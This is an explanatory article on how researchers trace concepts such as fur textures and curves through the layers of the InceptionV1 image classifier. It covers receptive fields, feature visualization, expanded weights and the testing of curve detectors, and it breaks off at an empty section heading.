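# Tracing how image networks build concepts such as floppy ears from textures such as fur

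## What it means to trace a concept through a network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns a label such as "Labrador retriever". Many classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer holds dozens or hundreds of small detectors whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. Researchers call each detector a unit (also a channel or, loosely, a neuron). A feature is the property of the image that a unit responds to. Units in the layers closest to the pixels respond to edges and colour contrasts, and some units in later layers respond to textures such as fur. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports units in still later layers that respond to floppy ears, wheels and whole dog heads.

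To trace a concept is to explain the unit that responds to it by the units in earlier layers. For a unit that responds to floppy ears, this means finding which earlier units make it respond, then which units make those respond, and so on down to the pixels. The order of the layers is consistent with the network building fur from edges and ears from fur, but it doesn't establish that the network does this. A fur unit can come before an ear unit and contribute almost nothing to it, and units that respond to outlines are in the same early layers and may contribute as much as fur units or more.

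Most of the examples that people have traced by hand come from one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for a competition to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). About a hundred of those classes are dog breeds, which probably explains why so much of the network responds to fur, snouts and ears. The network has around 10,000 units, according to the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. The thread's organisers thought that was few enough for a group to go through one at a time. Starting nearest the pixels, the layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on.

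### How one unit computes its response

A unit in a convolutional network such as InceptionV1 has a small grid of numbers, called weights, for each unit in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid has 25 weights, one for each relative position, such as directly below or one step to the left. At a given place in the image, the unit multiplies each earlier response by the weight for its relative position, then adds up the products and a constant. It then applies the ReLU function, written as max(x, 0) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit repeats this calculation with the same weights across the image, which makes the operation a convolution and produces a map of responses. In mixed3a, each map is a 28 by 28 grid.

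A positive weight is excitatory: when the earlier unit responds at that position, the later one responds more. A negative weight is inhibitory.

In an invented example, a unit has only two inputs, both at the same position, and a constant of zero. Its weight from a fur unit is +1, and its weight from a unit for pointed tips is −1.5. On a spaniel's ear, the fur unit responds at 2 and the tip unit at 0.5, so the response is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. On the upright ear of a German shepherd, both input units respond at 2, so the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. On the dog's flank, where there is plenty of fur and no pointed tip, the response is 2, which is higher than on the spaniel's ear. The unit therefore responds to fur where pointed tips are weak or absent, but anyone who tested it only on ears would mistake it for a detector of floppy ears.

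A unit that takes input from fur units could become a real ear detector if its weights vary by position. It might have positive weights from fur units in the middle of its grid, positive weights from curve units along the lower border, and negative weights from fur units beyond that border. It would then respond to fur that ends in a rounded edge, and the fur on an animal's flank would not be enough to activate it. If the fur weights are instead equal and positive at all 25 positions in the grid, and nothing else matters much, the unit just responds to a larger patch of fur. The positions of the weights therefore matter as much as their sizes.

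The layer before mixed3a has 192 units, so a mixed3a unit with a 5 by 5 grid has 192 × 25 = 4,800 weights to account for. In mixed4a the same arithmetic gives 12,000. The network does not store these weights directly. To save computation, it first reduces the 192 units to 16 intermediate ones with a convolution of width 1, then applies the 5 by 5 grids. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together to get the connections between units, and they acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU in between. Pictures of "the weights" in these layers are therefore approximations.

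### Why textures come before parts

A unit can respond only to what lies inside its receptive field, the patch of the input image that can affect it at one position. The patch grows from layer to layer by a simple rule:

new size = old size + (kernel width − 1) × current stride

The kernel width is the width of the grid of weights. The current stride is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring positions in the layer that supplies the input. It starts at 1 and doubles whenever a layer moves its grid two steps at a time. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the same result as a single sum over all layers. They also show that in a network with branches, the path with the longest reach sets the size of the receptive field, provided that the paths stay centred on the same spot.

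From mixed3a onward, each layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches for convolutions of width 1, 3 and 5 and for max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in a small neighbourhood. The calculation below for the widest branch uses the kernel widths and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list.

| Step | Kernel width | Current stride | Receptive field after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
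| conv2d0 | 7 | 1 | 7 pixels |
| max pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| max pooling | 3 | 4 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 8 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 8 | 91 |
| max pooling | 3 | 8 | 107 |
| mixed4a | 5 | 16 | 171 |

The input image is 224 pixels wide, so an ear that spans a third of it is about 75 pixels long. That is too long to fit in the receptive field of any unit in mixed3a, but it fits in the widest ones in mixed3b. Fur repeats, so a patch only 20 or 30 pixels across contains most of what distinguishes it from grass or brick.

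Size only partly explains why ear detectors appear in later layers. A distant dog's ear may be 20 pixels long and would fit into the window of a much earlier layer. But its detector has to combine simpler responses, such as those to a curved edge in one place and a stretch of texture in another, and earlier layers must compute these first. The ReLU is also necessary because, without it, two convolutions in a row would amount to one wider convolution, and extra layers would enlarge the window without adding new kinds of conditions.

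The field sizes in the table are upper limits. A unit in the width-1 branch of mixed3a still has a field of 27 pixels, because a width-1 convolution doesn't widen the field. Pixels near the edge of a field also affect the unit less than pixels in the middle, since fewer routes lead from them to the unit. With two convolutions of width 3 along a line, five pixels can affect the result, the central one by three routes and each end pixel by one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A 91-pixel field may therefore be too small in practice for a 75-pixel ear.

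A large receptive field allows a unit to detect a shape but does not prove that it does. A unit with a 171-pixel field can add up evidence of fur across the whole patch, regardless of where the fur ends.

### Two ways of naming a unit

Nobody labels the units during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one detects. The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and collect a unit's top-activating images, those to which it responds most strongly. If they all contain drooping ears, "floppy-ear detector" is a reasonable first guess, but the unit may be responding to something else in those photographs, such as fur, heads, collars or lawns. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the top images for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common until further analysis showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background.

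Feature visualization creates an image that excites a unit instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response, adjusts the pixels to increase that response, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that applied the method throughout InceptionV1, credits the core idea to 2009 work by Erhan and colleagues. Without further constraints, the method produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit but resembles nothing. Researchers therefore penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step to favour patterns that still excite the unit after such changes.

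The method helps show what causes a unit to respond, because it changes the picture only in ways that increase the response. In a photograph, by contrast, a lawn may appear only because dogs are often on lawns. However, the method usually produces one extreme example, and researchers disagree about how misleading such images can be. Photographs show the whole range of responses, from strong to weak.

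*Feature Visualization* shows why researchers use both optimized images and photographs. The optimized image for unit 143 in mixed4a has eyes and downward-curving edges, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. Mostly, it was the fur that stayed constant. The top-activating photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Although receptive fields in this layer reach 171 pixels, the unit is still best described as detecting a texture.

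### Circuits, and the older belief in a hierarchy

Once we have named the units for what they detect, we can interpret the connections between them. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them between adjacent layers. In a convolutional layer, each connection is a grid of weights, one for each relative position. A circuit for floppy ears would consist of the ear unit, the few earlier units that affect it most, the units that most affect those, and the grids of weights that connect them.

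A feature in a circuit can be a single unit or a direction, which is a weighted combination of units in a layer. Olah and colleagues allow for directions because some units respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single grid of weights between them stands for 25 possible connections. A trace that considers only units can also miss a step. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found features that the individual units did not show, including extra curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set.

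Before anyone had traced a circuit, people believed that image networks built up from edges to objects in a hierarchy of features. The introduction to the Circuits thread calls this the original narrative of deep learning, in which each unit combines features from the previous layer into something more abstract. Visualizations in the 2010s illustrated it. For a sample of units in an eight-layer ImageNet network, Zeiler and Fergus took each unit's nine strongest responses and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels to show which structures in the photographs had caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects in varying poses. Four years later, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post announcing the article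 of the same name, described a similar hierarchy in InceptionV1 but made a stronger claim, that the network uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects.

A gallery of this kind shows what appears at which depth, but not whether later layers use what appears in earlier ones. It would look the same if the dog-face units in Zeiler and Fergus's fourth layer took their input mostly from outline-like units in the third and ignored the textures.

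Other researchers, meanwhile, were arguing that such networks rely mainly on texture and local structure, and that supposed object detectors had been misinterpreted. Olah and colleagues observe that people on both sides lacked clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates highly with an object. Reading the weights is one way to tell them apart, but this work is unfinished. Much of the field has since moved to language models, but interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's published list of open problems for image models still includes finding clear patterns in how a network builds one unit from earlier ones.

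### What a full trace must show

A full trace of a floppy-ear unit must show what each unit along the path detects, how the weights connect these units, that the connections affect the floppy-ear unit's response to real images, and that no other path produces that response.

Researchers first name what each unit detects, because a mistake in the name carries into every later step. If the "fur" unit responds to any fine parallel lines, then "ears come from fur" is false even if researchers read the weights correctly. To test a name, they can use photographs, optimized images, and artificial stimuli drawn to vary one property at a time. Olah and colleagues, who drew such stimuli for curves, concede that even a full set of tests could miss a rare second stimulus that also activates the unit.

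Researchers usually examine the strongest connections and check that their layout makes sense. This leaves out many small weights, which Olah and colleagues say they do not understand even in their best case. Small weights can matter together, since a hundred inputs that each add 0.02 have the same effect as one that adds 2.

Weights alone also don't show how much one unit contributes to another on a given photograph. The contribution is the weight multiplied by the first unit's response, so a unit with a weight of 0.3 and a response of 5 contributes 1.5, while a unit with a weight of 2 that doesn't respond to dogs contributes nothing to the detection of a dog's ear. Attribution methods estimate these contributions for each image. Ablation tests them by setting the fur unit to zero, or to its typical value, and measuring how far the ear unit's response falls. Zeiler and Fergus did something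 similar to the pixels by sliding a grey square across photographs. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

Ruling out other routes is harder. In the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, separate paths for left-facing and right-facing heads converge on a unit that responds to both, but parts of the head also influence the later units without passing through either path. An ear unit could likewise lose a third of its response when the fur units are silenced and get the rest from outlines, so fur would be necessary for its full response but far from sufficient. Researchers can check for this by ablating everything except the proposed circuit and measuring the fraction of the original behaviour that remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness.

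## Fur: from pixels to a texture detector in InceptionV1

The published trace of fur covers the first five layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. In 2020, researchers on the Circuits thread sorted all 1,056 units in these layers by hand into families, such as line detectors and fur detectors, whose members respond to variants of the same pattern. They judged each unit by the image optimized to activate it, the photographs that activated it, and its connections from the previous layer and to later units. The work grew out of Chris Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every unit. Some units got whole articles, while many got a few minutes. The researchers called the families ad hoc and had low confidence in some of them. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the group had covered about 80% of early vision.

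### Edges and colour contrasts

Most units in conv2d0 are either colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, or Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its borders, or in mathematical terms a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

g(x, y) = cos(2πx/λ + φ) × exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

Here λ is the width of one light and one dark stripe together, φ sets where the stripes lie, and σ sets how slowly they fade. Rotating the axes gives filters for other angles. InceptionV1's versions are messier than those in other networks. The Circuits researchers suspect that the training signal reached the first layers poorly because the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

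A single Gabor filter is a poor detector of hair. If its weighted sum is 3 at an edge with the light side on the left, the sum is −3 at an edge with the light side on the right, and the ReLU turns that into 0. A strand of hair has one edge of each kind, so the filter misses one of them.

However, Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs. The partner's sum is −3 at the first edge and 3 at the second, so it responds exactly where the original filter doesn't. A unit in conv2d1 that adds the two responses gets 3 in both cases. If s is the original filter's sum, the unit computes

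max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0) = |s|

This still leaves gaps where s is zero, because the filter's stripes are a quarter of a cycle out of step with the image's. Another pair at the same angle, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, can fill these gaps. On an ideal striped pattern, the four responses then add up to between 3 and about 4.2, wherever the stripes lie. The convolution in conv2d1 has width 1, so the unit combines all four filters at a single position. The max pooling just before it also adds some tolerance to shifts.

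The Circuits researchers call these units complex Gabor detectors, after the complex cells in the brain's visual system. They respond to edges at a particular angle and are relatively insensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is lighter. Their response should therefore vary little from strand to strand in a patch of hair.

### From edges to hair

Units in conv2d2 have a 3 by 3 grid of weights, so they can combine edges at different positions. About a quarter of them respond to single lines longer than a Gabor pattern. Others respond to tiny curves and corners, or to textures, including hatching, fine detail (high frequency) and broad, smooth variation (low frequency).

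Line detectors and texture detectors can use the same inputs. If a unit has positive weights from a vertical-edge detector in the middle column of its grid and negative weights on either side, it responds to a single vertical line. If the weights are positive at all nine positions, it responds to a patch of vertical stripes, and adding equal weights from a horizontal-edge detector would make it respond to cross-hatching too. Fur and outline detectors therefore both depend on edge units in conv2d1. Silencing those units would damage both, so an experiment that compares how fur and outlines contribute to an ear has to intervene in a later layer.

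The next step is a family of units in mixed3a called fur precursors, which respond to small stretches of hair-like texture. This step is the least documented. The Circuits thread explains how mixed3a units detect black-and-white images, small circles and triangles, but it does not explain fur precursors in the same way. Hatching and high-frequency units are the obvious candidates for their inputs. Readers can check this in the interactive diagrams, which list the 50 units in the previous layer with the strongest connections to any chosen unit.

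That ranking uses the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a grid. It measures the strength of a connection but not how the weights are arranged. For example, a 3 by 3 grid with three weights of +1, three of 0 and three of −1 has a norm of about 2.45, as does a grid with 0.82 at every position.

### How a unit detects a parting

The oriented fur detectors in mixed3b respond to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. According to the Circuits researchers, the network builds them by placing fur precursors so that their hair directions converge. A small example with invented weights shows how this can work. The unit takes input from two precursors, one for hair that slopes down to the left and one for hair that slopes down to the right. Each has a 3 by 3 grid whose three rows are identical:

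| Precursor | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair sloping down to the left | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hair sloping down to the right | −1 | 0 | +1 |

At a vertical parting, the hair falls away to the left on the left side and to the right on the right side. If each precursor responds at 1 wherever its own direction is present and at 0 elsewhere, the unit's responses are:

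| Patch of fur | From left-sloping hair | From right-sloping hair | Response after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parted down the middle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All sloping left | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All sloping right | 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| Sloping inwards from both sides | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The unit needs both position and direction to tell parted fur from uniform fur. If its only precursor responded to fur of any direction, both kinds would produce the same input at every position, so no grid of weights could distinguish them. If it had both precursors but every weight were +1, its response to either patch would be 9. Rotating the grids, and using precursors for hair rotated by the same angle, gives a detector for a parting at another angle.

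A parting detector built from hair directions has to compare the left side of a patch with the right, so it has to be in one of the mixed3b branches with a convolution of width 3 or 5. Units in the pooling branch can't make this comparison, because that branch applies max pooling and then a convolution of width 1. Pooling discards the location of the response it keeps, so the Circuits researchers draw these units' weights as equal across the pooled area.

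These detectors already respond to more than texture, because rearranging the same patches of hair can stop them from activating. The explanation of how they work is plausible, but the evidence is thin. There is only a brief description and a diagram of weights, whereas curve detectors have also been tested on artificial drawings. Testing the fur detectors on hair drawn at controlled angles, or silencing one precursor at a time, would show whether they depend on direction as the diagram suggests.

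### Multiplying out the weights

As in mixed3a, the 5 by 5 grids of mixed3b apply to a few intermediate units, here 32 of them, and researchers multiply the two sets of weights together. The weight from a mixed3a unit i at relative position p is a sum over the intermediate units b:

W(i, p) = Σ A(i, b) × B(b, p)

A(i, b) is the weight from unit i to intermediate unit b, and B(b, p) is the weight from b to the final unit at position p. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) calls the results expanded weights. The paper skips the intermediate units because they compress so much information that they often respond to several unrelated things. In practice, the researchers remove each non-linear operation or replace it with the closest linear one, then calculate expanded weights as gradients, the rates at which the later unit's response changes with the earlier unit's.

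The missing ReLU on the intermediate units can change the conclusion. Suppose the parting detector gets its input through two intermediate units, A and B. Unit A has a weight of +1 from left-sloping hair and −1 from right-sloping hair, and the detector adds A's responses in the left column only. Unit B has the opposite signs, and the detector adds B's responses in the right column only. Multiplying these weights together gives the grids in the example above, which predict a response of 0 to uniform fur.

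The actual calculation gives 3. When all the hair slopes left, A responds at 1 in each of the three positions on the left. On the right, B's sum is −1 at each position, but the ReLU turns it into 0, so it doesn't cancel A's response. The unit responds more strongly to parted fur, at 6, but it also responds to uniform fur at half that strength, and someone who read only the expanded weights would miss this and think the unit detected only partings.

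A connection can also disappear from the expanded weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, reports that fifteen units in mixed3a respond to a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. The boundary detector mixed3b 345 takes input from units for both arrangements, so a high-frequency unit two layers back, conv2d2 89, excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, and the two units seem unconnected. Tracing a mixed3b fur detector directly back to conv2d2 could miss the hatching units in the same way.

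Expanded weights can also make a circuit easier to understand. Mixed3b 208 responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its field. It combines several mixed3a units that compare colour with black and white, and expanding its weights back to conv2d2 shows that their joint effect is to inhibit the unit when there is colour in the centre. Voss and colleagues suggest checking doubtful cases by calculating the gradient on a particular image, where it is clear which ReLUs are active, or by finding the largest gradient that any image can produce between two units.

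### Units with no simple description

Mixed3b contains units at different levels of abstraction. Some respond to simple arrangements of colour, while others respond to the boundaries of objects or, crudely, to small heads. The Circuits researchers admit that many other units have no simple explanation in terms of lines and textures but are not yet specific to an object. Some of these seem to be on the way to detecting a particular animal body part but still respond to many other things.

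This is a serious obstacle to tracing an ear, because an ear detector in a later layer would probably take input from such units. If it got 40% of its excitation on a photograph from a unit that responds to drooping flaps, fur, folded cloth and several other patterns, nobody could say how much of that 40% was due to fur. Going back another layer may not help, since the unit's inputs may include both fur precursors and curves, and its response to an ear may depend on how they combine. Leaving out the unclear units would make the circuit tidier, but it would then contain only the parts that could be named.

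Labelling units automatically doesn't solve this either. The Circuits researchers compared their families with labels from a method that matches units to annotated objects in photographs. They found many mixed3b units that looked like familiar curve, boundary or eye detectors but were labelled with objects they correlated with only weakly. Unit 372 correlated best with cats, though it appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left. The hand labels are also open to doubt because they rely partly on optimized images, whose reliability *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) questions.

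### Fur and the dogs in ImageNet

The Circuits researchers think the fur circuit is probably quite specific to ImageNet's focus on dogs. Training changes a weight only if the change helps reduce errors in the final classification, so a fur detector develops only if later units can use it. The network has to distinguish many dog breeds, and the coat is sometimes the best clue. For instance, ImageNet has separate classes for flat-coated and curly-coated retrievers, which have similar outlines. A detector for hair direction is far more useful for this task than it would be for distinguishing scenes such as kitchens and beaches.

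This explanation is reasonable but untested. ImageNet also contains cats, bears and monkeys, which might be enough to produce fur detectors without any dogs. The cleanest test would be to train the same network without the dog classes. Olah and colleagues found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, but their examples are curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, not fur detectors. They also warn against matching units across networks by correlation alone, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would respond to many of the same photographs.

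### What other studies add

In an earlier study of a different network, VGG-19, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016) reached a broader conclusion, which they stated in their title, *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took a layer's responses to a photograph, replaced one unit's map with the sum of all the maps, and set the other maps to zero. They then optimized an image to reproduce these altered responses. The resulting images were textures, which became more colourful and intricate in later layers. This fits a path from edges to fur, but the method favours textures because it makes one unit respond all over the image. A curve detector would fill the image with curves and could be mistaken for a detector of a curly texture. They also showed only five units from each of five layers, for two photographs, out of 5,504 units in the network.

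More recent work on InceptionV1 supports the idea of families. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) recorded the responses of mixed3b to images in 16 rotations and their mirror images. She trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder to predict all 32 sets of responses from the original image alone. It also learned how each feature changes under rotation and reflection, so she could score two features as similar if some rotation or reflection turned one into the other. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families previously sorted by hand, which makes it less likely that the families are just a convenient way to group features. The study didn't examine the weights from mixed3a, so it doesn't test how partings arise from fur precursors.

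Gorton also notes that researchers no longer favour analysing single units, because a network can spread one feature over several of them. This weakens the original chain even near the pixels. For example, the Circuits researchers could not categorise unit 44 in conv2d1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* separates it into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the width-5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. A diagram of one unit's 5 by 5 grids may therefore show only part of how the network computes a feature.

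In later layers, the order of fur and body parts may reverse. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) reports a circuit that starts in mixed4b with features for left-facing and right-facing animals. Both lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to mixed4d features for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dog legs. If this is correct, the network uses evidence of a face to detect a particular kind of fur, as well as using fur to detect body parts.

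The links in that circuit are only loosely established, though. To find them, Bozoukov removed all the activity at the image position most closely related to a feature, found the position in the next layer that changed most, and chose the feature that best matched the activity there. Since this removes everything at the position, the effect may come from something other than the feature. He also describes the mixed4c feature inconsistently, once as a detector of animal faces and once as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image.

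Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. Gorton found that it appears to combine two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. An ear detector that takes input from unit 376 could be using either feature, and its connection to the unit would not show which.

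## Curves and boundaries: the most thoroughly checked trace

A dog's ear has a mostly curved outline as well as fur. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves in four successive layers, including ten in mixed3b, the same layer as the oriented fur detectors. Gorton calls these ten probably the best characterised units in the network. The Circuits researchers chose to study them closely because nearly everyone accepts that image networks detect edges, many people doubted reports of units for ears and faces, and curves lie between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels for a person to follow every path back to them.

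According to Olah and colleagues, the units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. The widest receptive fields in mixed3b are 91 pixels across, enough to fit a little over a quarter of a circle of that radius. Each unit responds most to one orientation, such as an arch or a bowl, and less as the curve rotates away from that orientation.

The ten orientations are spaced somewhat unevenly, whereas even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart. The ten bell-shaped ranges of response together span the full circle, but the response is weak in two large gaps. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps, as do the extra curve features that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders.

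### How the network builds a curve detector

The curve detectors in mixed3b build on simpler detectors in the two layers before it. In conv2d2, some units respond to several small curves nested inside one another, and others to an edge with short lines projecting from it. Units in mixed3a respond to single curves. The units in both layers also respond weakly to their preferred curve turned by 180 degrees, so a unit for an arch gives a small response to a bowl. The researchers call this second response an echo, and the mixed3b units don't have one.

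The mixed3b units take their input mainly from these earlier curve detectors and from line detectors. When an earlier and a later curve detector have the same orientation, the 5 by 5 grid of weights between them is strongly positive along the arc of the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. At each point along the arc, a smaller curve tangent to the arc there excites the later unit. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc.

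A small example with invented numbers shows what the negative weights do. A later unit for arches has a weight of +1 from an early arch detector and −1 from an early bowl detector, at each of five positions along the arc. Each early detector responds at 4 to its own curve, at 1 to the opposite curve and at 2 to a straight line. If every stimulus passes through all five positions, the results are:

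| Stimulus | Positive weights only | Positive and negative weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arch | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × (4 − 1) = 15 |
| Bowl | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × (1 − 4) = −15, which the ReLU turns into 0 |
| Straight line | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × (2 − 2) = 0 |

The negative weights remove both the echo and the response to straight lines. The real units still respond somewhat to straight edges, perhaps because they also take input from line detectors.

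The earlier detectors can differ slightly in orientation from the later one. Neighbouring positions in the grid are 8 pixels apart, so the outermost positions are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance, a curve of radius 60 turns by about 31 degrees. An earlier detector tilted by 15 degrees therefore fits one end of the arc better than the middle. Olah and colleagues often see this in the weights, which are stronger on the side where the two orientations match.

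The whole pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the later unit. The researchers call this equivariance. Because of it, someone who understands one of the ten circuits more or less understands the other nine.

### Testing what the units respond to

Olah and colleagues list seven tests of whether these units detect curves, and they consider the tests generally useful for studying other features. Four of the tests check how the units respond to optimized images, dataset images, synthetic curves and rotation.

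The optimized images always contained curves, even when the researchers rewarded differences between the images. This rules out the possibility that curves just happened to appear in the photographs that excited the units. Many of the photographs that most excite one unit, mixed3b 379, are of clocks, so someone who saw only photographs might think it detects clocks. Rewarding differences would probably also have revealed any other pattern that excited the unit as much as a curve. But optimized images show only the strongest responses, and the unit could still respond weakly to something quite different.

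In the optimized images, short lines cross the curve at right angles, and these lines slightly increase the detector's response. Nobody knows why curve detectors have this preference. One suggestion is that it helps them contribute to fur detection, since hair often sticks out from the edge of an animal. Others are that it reflects wheel spokes and clock markings, or that it is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. Networks trained on scene photographs from Places365 have the same preference, which is weak evidence against the fur explanation. But if hairs along an ear's edge do excite a curve detector, its response to the ear is partly a response to fur.

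Unit 379 is active in about 11% of cases. The researchers sampled dataset images at random from every level of its response, including the negative sums that the ReLU would turn into zero. The strongest responses came from clear curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat, slightly off-angle or otherwise imperfect. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The unit is therefore unlikely to have one meaning when it responds strongly and another when it responds weakly.

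The researchers also risked seeing curves because they expected them. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly unit 379 had responded to each. He divided them into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve and curves facing another way, and these groups matched different levels of response well.

The match is less impressive across the whole dataset because strong responses are rare. Cammarata's labels imply that most of the curves in the dataset activate the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors, which is plausible. If one image in 1,000 activates the unit strongly, and a person mislabels 1% of the other 999 as curves, the mistakes outnumber the strong responses by about ten to one.

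The researchers also weighted each level of response by its frequency to estimate its share of the unit's total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The remaining 45% is a lot for a supposedly pure detector, but some of it came from curves that Cammarata had missed. To find them, the researchers multiplied each mixed3a response by its weight and optimized an image to show which inputs had mattered. Many of the "unrelated" photographs turned out to contain faint curves. This evidence is good but not entirely independent, because curve and line detectors supply most of the input, so an image made from their contributions would tend to look curved anyway.

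Synthetic curves avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know what they drew. They varied the curves' radius and orientation, and the best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average for the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, so the units can't be responding to some texture or object that often comes with curves.

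The researchers also used the drawings to test whether any shape with the right orientation would excite a unit. They drew angles made of two straight lines and found that a unit responded when either line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled the curve. The response increased each time they rounded the corner further. The units therefore respond best to actual curves, although edges and angles excite them to some extent. Their responses are also fragile, and sometimes shifted by several standard deviations after changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see.

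In the rotation test, the researchers gradually turned photographs that activated one unit. That unit's response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the unit for the next orientation became active. Rotation leaves the colours and most of the texture in a photograph unchanged, so a unit that responded to colour or texture wouldn't behave this way. The test also shows that the ten units are versions of the same detector, which might not be clear from testing each unit separately.

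### Testing the explanation of the circuit

A unit can pass all four of these tests even if researchers are wrong about how it works. The other three tests examine the circuit itself: how the network builds the unit, how later units use it, and whether someone can rebuild it by hand.

We can read the weights from mixed3a to check whether unit 379 also detects something else. If it also detected a particular shade of green, for example, some colour unit would probably have a large weight to it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of this, although the many small weights they don't understand could produce a weak response to something else.

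How later layers use a unit is evidence of its role in the network. A unit might respond reliably to curves, yet later units might use it only as a sign of something else, such as clutter. The curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, with weights placed where the curves should be. Some of the resulting units in mixed4a come close to detecting object parts. Unit 406 seemed at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, whose rims contain several curves. An ear detector could combine curves in a similar way.

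In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built curve detectors with weights they had chosen themselves. Olah explained in his 2020 talk that the copy has hundreds of units over five layers, and that a small Python program fills in the weights. AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the copy has around 50,000 parameters, and that one of the authors set them without looking at the original network.

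The copy follows the steps that the researchers had read from the weights. It combines Gabor filters into rough lines, rough lines into cleaner lines and early curves, and those into full curve detectors. At each step, the earlier units have positive weights along the tangent of the larger shape. Because so many units are rotated versions of one another, Shah estimates that there is about 50 times less to understand than the circuit's size suggests, which would reduce its 50,000 parameters to the equivalent of about 1,000.

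The hand-built units respond much like the originals to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This rules out the common error of giving an explanation that sounds complete but leaves out something the detector needs. But two different programs can produce the same output, so the match doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same method, and evidence for that has to come from the original weights.

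According to Shah, the hand-built copy isn't as robust to colour and texture as the original. In work on the circuit, Cammarata studied how shape units take in more sophisticated texture and colour units from layer to layer, and the simple account in terms of lines and curves seems incomplete here. This matters for a spaniel's ear, whose edge is uneven hair in several shades. The copy explains how the network detects a clean arc, but it explains much less of how the network finds the same arc in fur.

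### Boundaries between objects

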